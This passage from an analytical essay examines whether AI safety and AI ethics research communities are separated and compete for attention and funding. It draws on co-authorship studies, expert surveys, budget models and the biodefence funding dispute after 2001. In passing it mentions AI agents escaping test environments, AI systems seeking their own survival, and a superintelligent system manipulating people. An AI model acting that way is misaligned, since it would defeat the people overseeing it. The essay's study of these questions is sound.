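The 100 collaborations across the divide count only once in the overall figure, but they count in full against each community's own figure. For a safety researcher's own circle, 73.5% is more informative: about one collaboration in four crosses the divide. If the communities were the same size and people chose co-authors without regard to field, about half would cross.

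### Authors who do both

Mixed authors make up 51% of the network (2,328 people), and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted them. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or ethics, but their sorting rule seems to make this impossible. Every paper by a pure safety author is a pure safety paper, so its co-authors all have at least one safety paper and cannot be pure ethics authors. A network of exclusive authors would therefore have no collaborations across the divide, and the figure would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side, perhaps based on which side's keywords their papers matched more often.

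If so, the headline figure makes the communities look more distinct than they are, because it groups researchers whose work is 55% safety with those who work only on safety.

The method also makes co-authors' labels somewhat more alike, because a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. Suppose two people write a joint paper full of safety terms, and each has also written a short paper on fairness. The joint paper could cause both to be labelled safety authors, and their collaboration would then count as evidence that safety researchers work with each other. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had randomly shuffled the labels. Shuffling breaks the link between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so the comparison cannot show how much of the 83.1% comes from this effect. A better test would label each member of a pair using only the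 papers they wrote without the other.

### What the keywords measure

The safety keywords include "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), "explainability", "testing" and "validation". The ethics keywords include "AI governance", "AI regulation" and "misinformation". A paper on preventing customers from making a shop's chatbot swear could therefore count as safety, while a paper on international regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe could count as ethics or mixed. The instructions for the language model also described safety as a technical subject and ethics as a social, moral and philosophical one. So the study separates technical from social research at least as much as it separates extreme risks from present harms.

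Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on papers they had sorted by hand. The keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model removed these false matches fairly well, and its decisions matched one human checker's in 109 of 120 cases and another's in 113. However, it was used only to decide whether a paper stayed in the study, and the score that placed a paper on one side or the other still came from the keywords.

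### The people in between

In the study's co-authorship network, the best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% were on 58.0%. The study's abstract describes this result as 5% of papers accounting for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities, but the analysis measured authors, not papers.

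Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the labels, the top 5% of authors were still on 86.4% of the chains of co-authors between the fields. The real divide between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points to that share, because people with many co-authors connect most researchers to most others, whatever the subject. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the top 5%'s share to 50.8% in the real network and 47.5% with shuffled labels, so the links between the fields are not unusually fragile either.

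Another test asked how many pairs of authors could reach each other through a given number of co-author links.

| Number of links | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field were connected by five links or fewer, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which is evidence that the fields are separated. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be this close, so some of the distance between the fields reflects how loosely ethics researchers are connected to each other.

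The communities seem to be separate, although the size of the gap is uncertain. The labels are only one possible cause. Someone who interviews welfare claimants and someone who studies the internal workings of neural networks have different training and methods, and might never write a paper together even if both called their work "AI safety". The study also does not compare the two communities with another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language technology, to show how much separation ordinary specialisation produces.

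Co-authorship data do not show whether either side lost money or staff. The number of papers in the study rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so both communities could have grown while remaining apart. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), a book chapter, argues that the idea that the two communities compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources rests mostly on misunderstandings, a claim that co-authorship data cannot confirm or refute.

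### What AI researchers think of catastrophic risk

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that the labels do not reflect a simple split between people who fear catastrophe and people who dismiss it. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100), which is consistent because a risk can deserve attention and still get too much of it.

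The groups differed more on whether the risks are overstated than on whether they matter. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answers were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about them | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

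Field's averages for safety researchers probably come from just seven people, because all nine are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers he invited came through the fellowship that funded the survey. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people he contacted responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part.

Many respondents did not know the safety community's vocabulary. Some 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Those who knew the concept were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who worry about catastrophe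 have more reason to read about it. The four readings he assigned at random had no clear effect on respondents' views, but only 87 people reached that stage.

Forty-two percent of respondents agreed with another of Field's statements, that human-level AI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". The statement combines a forecast with a judgment about priorities, so the answers do not show whether respondents disagreed about the forecast or the priorities. Their forecasts may also have changed, because AI systems have advanced a great deal since Field published the results in February 2025.

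### A close-knit community

Vocabulary can matter in hiring if an interviewer treats it as a sign of competence. In 2024 Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community, based on observations of online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings. Close networks and shared jargon helped a fairly small group gain a large influence on policy, and its members relied heavily on trust and reputation. The ethnographers also saw a danger that members of the community would come to think too much alike.

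A community of this kind can recruit quickly, because somebody usually knows the applicant. It can also overlook a good statistician who has spent ten years on discrimination in lending but has never posted on the community's forums. The ethnography makes this plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens, for instance by sending employers matched applications that differ only in whether they call the same skills "safety" or "ethics". *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that comparable research on AI ethics is lacking, so it is also hard to say whether the safety community is unusually closed.

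### Shared problems and venues

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers. Because there was no peer-reviewed conference exclusively for AI safety, they took the safety papers from an earlier collection and from the publications of research groups and individuals. This difference may itself keep the two groups apart, because ethics researchers can submit to a specialist conference, while safety researchers have to choose between general machine learning conferences and less formal outlets such as blogs and preprints.

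Some subjects and methods belonged almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their studies, which safety researchers hardly ever did. Only the safety papers described monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. But both fields worked on unreliable benchmarks, malicious use, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what a model is doing. Both also used autoencoders, which help find patterns inside a neural network. Ethics researchers used them to look for bias, and safety researchers used them to look for the concepts a model had learned.

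The titles and abstracts of the two groups have also become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. The fields may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may instead be making scientific prose more uniform. They sorted papers largely by source, so a paper on jailbreaking at an ethics conference counts as ethics, whereas the keyword method might have classified it as safety.

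Some researchers already work across the boundary. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed and interviewed experts about research with human participants. Its research team came from computing and information science and focused on areas including responsible AI and systems safety. Three members also engaged with technical AI safety.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both "safe" and "ethical" in its name, and in July 2026 it published Roytburg and Miller's study in its conference proceedings. Roytburg and Miller note that even this association's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They propose joint tracks with reviewers from both fields, and shared tests that a model could pass only by both resisting jailbreaks and treating different groups fairly. Researchers who wanted to do well on such a test would have a practical reason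 to find a co-author from the other field.

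## Whether work on present harms and work on extreme risks compete

People who say that work on present harms and work on extreme risks compete can mean different things. Worry about extinction might reduce worry about discrimination. Projects on extreme risks might take money or staff from projects on present harms. Or the work itself might conflict, so that a good remedy for one danger does nothing for the other or makes it worse. Researchers can study jailbreaks and fairness together, but they and the officials who read their results still have limited time.

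### Concern, resources and the work itself

The best evidence is about how worried people are, and it mostly counts against the claim that extreme risks distract from present harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the May 2023 reply that put present harms first, has since said he was wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year before the experiments appeared. He also doubts that distraction has occurred among the coalitions that lobby on AI policy, which he thinks have often benefited from each other without wanting to work together.

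Resources can still compete when nobody's concern has changed, if the budget is fixed.

In the work itself, the two can be complements. Suppose an outside auditor needs $60,000 to negotiate access to a company's model and set up secure computers. Testing the model for discrimination then costs $40,000, and testing whether it can help with cyberattacks costs another $40,000. The totals, in thousands of dollars, are:

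Two separate audits: 2 × (60 + 40) = 200

One joint audit: 60 + 40 + 40 = 140

Once somebody has paid for the cyber tests, adding the discrimination tests costs $40,000 instead of $100,000. An office that collects incident reports could save money in the same way by using the same staff and legal power to record both wrongful arrests and AI agents that escape a test environment. Bristow and colleagues list open letters that drew support from both communities, including one for a "safe harbour" to protect independent evaluators of AI models.

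There are limits to what the two kinds of work can share. An auditor can test a model's hacking ability before release, but may need a lender's records from after release to find out whether the lender treated applicants unfairly. The two sides may also disagree about which measures are worth funding. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing bias and toxic text from training data. Someone concerned with current harms might prioritise this, while someone concerned with losing control of AI might think it ineffective.

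Some projects belong to both categories. People usually count misinformation as a present harm, but the experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave harm from false information a 12.8% chance of being catastrophic. The choice of category for misinformation work could therefore change estimates of how much money goes to each.

### A simple model of the budget

Let *B* be the total budget for AI's dangers and *s* the share that goes to extreme risks. Funding for work on present harms, *N*, is whatever remains:

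N = (1 − s)B

Suppose the budget starts at $100 million, with 20% for extreme risks, and that this share then doubles to 40%.

| | Total budget (B) | Share for extreme risks (s) | Funding for present harms (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 million | 20% | $80 million |
| Budget stays fixed | $100 million | 40% | $60 million |
| Budget grows by a third | $133 million | 40% | $80 million |
| Budget grows by half | $150 million | 40% | $90 million |

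Work on present harms falls from 80% of the budget to 60% in each of the last three rows, but it receives less money in only one of them. A critic who complains that its share has fallen and a funder who replies that it is getting more money than ever can both be right.

Even the amount does not show whether crowding out has occurred, because crowding out is a fall compared with what would have happened otherwise. In the last row, present harms get $90 million. Suppose that without the warnings about extinction, the budget would have stayed at $100 million and the share for extreme risks at 20%. Present harms would then have received $80 million, so the warnings brought them an extra $10 million. But if the spread of chatbots would have raised the budget to $150 million anyway, with the same 20% share, present harms would have received $120 million. In that case the warnings cost them $30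 million, even though their funding rose. The accounts would look identical in both cases, so one also has to know whether the warnings attracted new money or redirected money that was already on its way.

The model also assumes that more money always buys more work, which may not hold when qualified teams are scarce. Suppose only ten teams can do competent audits, and eight of them work on present harms. If the total budget rises from $100 million to $150 million before anyone can train an eleventh team, the cost of each team rises from $10 million to $15 million. If funding for present harms rises from $80 million to $90 million, it now pays for six teams instead of eight, so 12.5% more funding buys a quarter less work. New teams would eventually ease the shortage, which is a reason to expect competition to be worst when interest in a subject grows quickly.

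Legislative time is even harder to expand. If a committee has 20 days a year for AI and increases its hearings on catastrophic risk from four days to eight, it has 12 days left for other AI issues, down from 16. It could avoid the loss by writing one bill that covers both present harms and catastrophic risks, or by taking the extra four days from a subject unrelated to AI.

### The case for distraction

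The distraction claim is most plausible when applied to institutions, because it then doesn't require anyone to stop caring about discrimination. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors, suggests that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. A few prominent warnings could therefore shift the focus of a whole field. Richards and his co-authors were mainly worried about dangers outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics, but the same mechanism could apply to present harms from AI.

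In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe a "visibility gap" in international AI governance. They argue that researchers have documented a wide range of harms, but some of the most influential international initiatives concentrate on abstract and mainly hypothetical ones. They attribute the gap to private interests, geopolitical priorities and differences in power.

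*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives an example of how such a gap could arise. In 2022 a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, placed a technology policy fellow in the office of US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. A foundation concerned with extreme risks had therefore helped supply expertise to an office with unusual influence over the agenda. The example shows access, but establishing what the office neglected as a result would require knowing what Heinrich's staff would have worked on without the fellow.

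Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and work on extreme risks could in theory inform each other, but argue that this fails when funders compare the two by multiplying probabilities by numbers of lives. If a catastrophe would prevent trillions of future people from existing, even a 1% chance of it outweighs almost any benefit to people alive today. A funder who applied this reasoning strictly would set *s* at 100%, so even a larger budget would provide no money for work on present harms.

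Most of the grants that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, made in 2025 went to causes other than AI. A funder can give great weight to future people and still divide its money among several causes, so the objection that concern for future people crowds out other causes is strongest against programmes that fund only work on catastrophic risks.

Loi and colleagues also argue that such calculations may undervalue harms with long chains of consequences. For instance, violations of rights could weaken democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate against an extreme threat. They acknowledge that it would take empirical research to establish how common this bias is.

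Other critics make stronger claims. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that existential-risk narratives divert policy attention and funding, and lead the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the claim about the public, at least over the course of a single survey.

Some criticisms don't depend on displacement. In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) examine a neighbouring dispute about whether robots could have rights. They argue that this debate gets too much attention compared with discrimination by existing systems, but they explicitly do not assume that attention to one comes at the other's expense. One of their conditions for a blind spot is that speculative debates are at least as prominent as research on documented harms. This condition could still be met if attention to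 discrimination doubled, as long as attention to robot rights doubled too. Their criticism is a judgment about what people ought to prioritise, so funding data cannot refute it. Many versions of the distraction claim also make a prediction about resources, which data can test.

Present harms can also be neglected for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies and academics overlook the risks that AI will erode people's skills or become addictive. Its explanations include legal duties, commercial incentives and the difficulty of identifying harms to mental life. Companies have more reason to work on discrimination and hate speech, which existing laws cover, so on this account some present harms lose attention to others. The paper leaves testing these explanations to later research.

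### Testing the argument's premises

Swoboda and colleagues set out to give the distraction claim the careful treatment it had rarely received in academic journals. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the group is not entirely neutral. They reconstruct the argument from opinion pieces and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

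- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
- technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks
- political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

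They accept that executives are prominent in AI policy, but note that many academics and members of civil society also signed the extinction statement. They add that executives in other industries have long influenced policy, and that tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play risks down. These points are good reason to doubt that the extinction label created the executives' power. They are weaker evidence about how executives use it, because a list of signatories does not show who gets meetings with ministers.

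On corporate framing, Swoboda and colleagues point to Google's reaction in February 2024, when its Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate images. The chief executive called the results unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. Google was willing to act on a present harm that publicly embarrassed it. The example is little evidence of whether it would act on harms that customers cannot see, such as a slightly lower score for some job applicants.

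Companies can also use the distraction claim. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A company may prefer to talk about present harms if it expects strict rules on its most advanced models, or about the future if it faces lawsuits over bias.

The main evidence on legislation comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In a paper published in January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues concluded that political leaders were not neglecting the present for the future. Later that year California enacted Senate Bill 53, which concerns catastrophic risk. The new law weakens their point about the veto, but it does not show that present harms received less attention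 as a result.

Swoboda and colleagues judge the distraction claim largely unsupported, though they concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction. Their method makes the claim easier to reject than it should be. They put all four effects into one premise, so anyone making the claim has to defend all of them, even though a single effect could be enough to cause distraction. They also leave out the most direct route to distraction, in which a donor or an official reads a warning and chooses one project over another.

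### Whether warnings attract investment

Critics often say that warnings about extinction advertise AI, because a machine that could end humanity must be extremely powerful. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price quotes this passage to criticise it. Bristow and colleagues add that these warnings can help companies recruit by making their work sound important, and can fuel an international race to build the most powerful systems.

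Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, according to the 2024 AI Index, an annual compilation of industry data which Swoboda and colleagues cite. They think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made investors more interested in AI and other people more afraid of it. The timing fits, and the 2023 total includes five months of investment that came before the extinction statement.

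This does not rule out a smaller effect. Investors who were already enthusiastic about ChatGPT might have paid somewhat more after hearing its makers compare AI with nuclear weapons, while others might have paid less because they expected a frightening technology to be regulated. A researcher could look for an effect by comparing companies whose executives signed the statement with similar companies whose executives dismissed it, before and after May 2023. The comparison would be rough, because the signatories led some of the most advanced companies and might have raised more money anyway.

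If warnings do attract investment, they could harm people without reducing funding for research on present harms. Private investment is not part of *B*, the budget for dealing with AI's dangers, but companies can use it to put more AI systems into hospitals, offices and courts, which gives auditors more to check. Suppose that checking existing systems properly would cost $100 million, and auditors have $80 million. If new investment raises the cost to $150 million while auditors' funding rises to $90 million, the share of the need they can cover falls from 80% to 60%, a decline that grant totals alone would not show.

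Swoboda and colleagues note that investment could also support work on both current problems and future risks, for instance if companies spent part of the money on safeguards. The net effect depends on how much of the money goes to safeguards and how much to selling more AI.

### Grunewald's evidence from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily for data on Grunewald, who in late 2023 examined whether concern about extinction had reduced attention or resources for present harms. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the extreme-risk side. He looked at policy, internet searches, social media followers, grants and a parallel with environmentalism. He considered each kind of evidence weak but thought the evidence as a whole gave some reason to doubt the distraction claim.

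President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms shifted resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, although introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one.

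Grunewald, however, counted Britain's AI Safety Summit that November as some evidence that attention to extreme risks was crowding out attention to present harms. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

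Two later decisions make the policy evidence less reassuring. The British technology secretary gave a similar reason in 2025 for excluding bias from the AI Security Institute's work, and so did the EU code's drafters for moving discrimination off the required list. If each body leaves a problem to the others, it may go unaddressed. But neither decision shows that concern about extinction displaced work on discrimination, because both had other plausible motives.

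President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which ended its provisions on both bias and powerful models. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes American national policy as largely stalled, and notes that many states have set up committees to study AI. When a government loses interest in regulating AI, advocates for action on present harms and advocates for action on extreme risks both lose, which gives them a reason to work together.

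Grunewald compared Google searches before and after concern about extinction surged in spring 2023. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher afterwards, as were searches for most of the critics and organisations he checked. He also used a statistical model to estimate the effect of interest in extinction, controlling for the general growth of interest in AI.

In Grunewald's model, ten of the 14 search topics showed no effect distinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction appeared to raise searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, and to lower searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics". Grunewald treated copyright as the one possible exception to his conclusion, and it is a poor measure because most copyright disputes have nothing to do with AI. But his estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, though small, at about a tenth of a standard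 deviation (95% confidence interval −0.24 to −0.02).

The estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was unlikely. A scandal at an AI company, for example, might lead people to search for both extinction and ethics. That would make the two interests appear to support each other and could hide some distraction. His data also end in 2023, so they don't cover the effects of the next three years of warnings.

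**Social media followers.** Prominent critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during and after the surge as before it. Narayanan, Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, all saw sudden increases. This is evidence that the critics did not lose their audience, but it does not show what that audience was reading about. A critic can gain thousands of followers by arguing about extinction, and those followers may have had little interest in present harms such as those from loan decisions.

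Three organisations that work on present harms received larger grants in 2023 than in 2021. The annual amounts below are the totals Grunewald listed, each divided by the length of the grant.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
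| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

Both Ford grants came in August 2023, after the extinction statement, but foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have begun considering them before the statement. The date of the MacArthur grant is less certain. All three recipients were already known to large foundations, so their success is weak evidence about smaller groups.

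Ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million in November 2023 for work on AI's current harms. The later Humanity AI pledge suggests that this interest lasted, although it may include renewals of grants made under the earlier promise. Of Grunewald's five kinds of evidence, later data best support the evidence on funding. These data make it unlikely that funding for present harms collapsed, but they cannot show whether it would have grown faster without competition from work on extreme risks.

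People who reject the claim that work on extreme AI risks distracts from present harms sometimes point out that few environmentalists accuse climate campaigners of distracting from the loss of birds or fish. Grunewald was not persuaded by this comparison. He thought environmentalists rarely make that complaint because almost nobody cares about current environmental damage while dismissing the more speculative effects of climate change, whereas many people care about AI's present harms and dismiss its extreme risks.

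### When preparation for extreme risks has to wait

Conversely, emphasis on present harms might delay preparation for extreme ones. Price was replying to the *Nature* editorial, which had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He argues that dismissing a real danger would be much worse than taking a false one seriously. Emergency doctors admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free in order to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that if AI might kill everyone, those who want to set the danger aside should carry a heavy burden of proof.

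His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had foreseen that the rubber seals could fail, and the day before the launch they recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The case shows how an organisation can dismiss a justified warning, but the reason was the launch schedule, not concern about a more immediate harm. It supports Price's point about the consequences of mistakes better than it supports the reverse claim.

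Someone who puts present harms first could reply that society will have time to change course. The Noema essay describes "checkpoints" on any path to extinction by AI, which would show that the danger had become more pressing. For instance, an AI system would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until the economy was fully automated. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would help, because a system much more intelligent than humans might manipulate people or get what it needed in other ways.

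Even a reliable checkpoint helps only if it comes early enough. Suppose that effective safeguards take five years to build and that the first clear sign appears three years before the danger. Waiting for the sign would leave people unprotected for two years:

5 − 3 = 2.

Whether emphasis on present harms delays preparation for extreme risks depends largely on how much the two kinds of work overlap. Preparation that takes five years could be finished in three if audits and incident reporting for existing systems had already completed two years' worth of it. That work would save no time if the extreme risk needed entirely different safeguards.

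Newsom's veto is the clearest case in which an argument about other harms helped to stop a measure against extreme ones. He objected that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. But he also worried that it would burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation, and either reason alone might have led him to veto it. Any delay to legislation was short, since Senate Bill 53 followed the next year.

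Political disputes over present harms could also damage work on extreme risks by association. A politician who dislikes rules on bias may come to distrust anything called "AI safety", including tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. The US government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute in 2025, which is consistent with this but does not prove it.

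Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction distracted from a more important disagreement about how likely and how large the risks are. People who agreed about that would mostly agree about priorities too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related point in its discussion of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. If the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, immediate harms from AI become relatively more important, but so do poverty, global health and climate change.

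A donor who stopped believing in extreme risks from AI might not give the money to work on AI's present harms instead. For example, a $100 million AI budget might include $40 million for extreme risks and $60 million for present harms. If the donor moves the whole $40 million to malaria nets, the share for extreme risks falls from 40% to zero, but present harms still receive $60 million.

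## What biodefence and climate policy show about displacement

Large grants for work on extreme risks from AI are only a few years old, so researchers have had little time to see whether they displaced other work. Biodefence and climate policy have longer records. In American biodefence, preparation for a possible mass attack competed for research money with work on diseases that already made people ill, much as work on extreme AI risks may compete with work on present harms. In climate policy, psychologists have tested whether worrying about one danger makes people worry less about others.

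### The budget after the anthrax letters

Letters containing anthrax spores, sent through the US mail in September and October 2001, killed five people. According to Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*, the attacks led seven federal departments and agencies to spend $41 billion against civilian bioterrorism. Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which funds research on infections within the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The budget figures below, in millions of dollars, come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a reply to its critics.

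| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence | NIAID non-biodefence | All NIH non-biodefence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 17,771 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 20,460 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 22,802 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 25,003 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 26,243 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 26,728 |
| 2006 (estimate) | 1,664 | 2,695 | 26,865 |

Biodefence spending grew almost fortyfold between 2001 and 2005. The total for 2003 was about $1.5 billion if $371 million for buildings is included.

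The funding increase followed a real attack, so it cannot be credited to the word "biodefence". The category had more influence on who received the money. NIAID set aside funds for biodefence projects and ranked dangerous organisms in three categories, with smallpox, anthrax and plague in A and less threatening ones in B and C. A microbiologist studying a harmless laboratory bacterium had a weaker claim to those funds than a colleague studying plague.

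Between 2000 and 2005, the non-biodefence share of NIAID's budget fell from 98% to 61%, but the amount rose by 52%. This matches the case in the simple budget model where an area's share falls but its funding grows. Non-biodefence spending across NIH as a whole rose by 50% over the same period, so NIAID's other research kept pace with fields that didn't have to compete with a comparable new programme. Growth at NIAID then slowed sharply, but it also slowed throughout NIH.

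### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005 *Science* published *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, in which Altman, Bassler and colleagues protested to the director of NIH that biodefence was diverting money from projects that mattered more to public health. *Biodefense spending by the numbers* (Miller, 2005) puts the number of signatories at 758. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005), all of them had reviewed or received grants in the affected fields, so they knew the system well and also had their own funding at stake.

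The microbiologists compared NIAID grants from 1996–2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned priority bioweapon agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457, and grants for model microbes, the well-understood species biologists use to study how cells work, fell from 490 to 289.

NIAID objected that the second period was eight months shorter than the first. This is a fair point, and the correction is simple. At the same monthly rate, a full five years would have produced

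289 × 60 ÷ 52 ≈ 333

grants for model microbes. The fall shrinks from 41% to 32%, and for other disease-causing microbes it shrinks from 27% to 16%. The unequal periods therefore explain less than half of either decline.

Another objection was that the microbiologists had counted awards from only four review panels, when 21 panels were reviewing NIAID's grants on bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 were doing so by 2004. Some of the missing grants may have gone through other panels. NIAID also warned against searching for keywords in grant summaries, because "plague" appeared in more summaries than there were grants to study the plague bacterium. After 2001 applicants had good reason to mention plague, so the figure of 497 probably overstates how much research had changed.

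The table combines the two sides' figures. The adjusted falls and the other percentages in NIAID's rows follow from the published counts.

| What is counted | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for model microbes, four panels | 1996–2000 and 2001–January 2005 | −41% |
| The same, adjusted for length | As above | −32% |
| Grants for other disease-causing microbes, four panels | As above | −27% |
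| The same, adjusted for length | As above | −16% |
| All NIAID non-biodefence research project grants | Yearly averages, 1996–2000 and 2001–2004 | +19% |
| | 1996 and 2005 | +34% |
| | 2000 and 2005 | +4% |
| | 2003 and 2005 | −6% |
| Money for those grants | 2003 and 2005 | +9% |

Whether NIAID's grant count rose or fell depends on the baseline year. It grew by a third from 1996 but declined from 2003, which NIAID attributed to the rising cost of each grant after its budget had flattened. But over roughly the periods that the microbiologists chose, NIAID's count still rose by 19%, so most of the disagreement comes from which category of grants each side counted.

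NIAID's category was so broad that it included AIDS research, which could grow while basic work on bacteria shrank. NIAID also reported that its total awards in bacterial physiology rose after the biodefence money arrived, but this total seems to include studies of anthrax and similar bacteria. A count of non-biodefence awards in bacterial physiology from all 30 panels would have tested the complaint much better. Miller compared the two sides' data and concluded that they did not give a clear picture.

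Later official figures are no easier to use. Since 2008 NIH has sorted projects by searching their text for terms that its experts select. According to NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026), the agency does not budget by these categories, and one project can count in several. A project on drug-resistant tuberculosis could therefore count towards both the biodefence and tuberculosis totals.

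### What would have happened to the money otherwise

NIAID argued that without the biodefence programme NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003, and that the administration had already decided to give the money to NIH, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security. If so, the money could not have gone to basic microbiology anyway. NIAID had an obvious interest in saying this, but its account is consistent with a later report in Scientific American. An anonymous scientist recalled NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, explaining that he had accepted an ambitious target for new drugs and vaccines to stop the Defense and Homeland Security departments from getting the job.

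*Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities* (Ross, 2007) quotes the microbiologists' recommendations, which included broadening NIH's definition of biodefence to cover basic microbial science. This would have put their work in the favoured category and might have brought them money without any cut to the biodefence budget. Richard Ebright, who organised the letter, told Ross two years later that no substantive change in policy or funding appeared to have followed.

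### Money taken from existing grants

In its 2005 reply, NIAID said the new biodefence funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other infectious-disease research, but in 2003 it had taken money from existing grants to pay for an anthrax vaccine.

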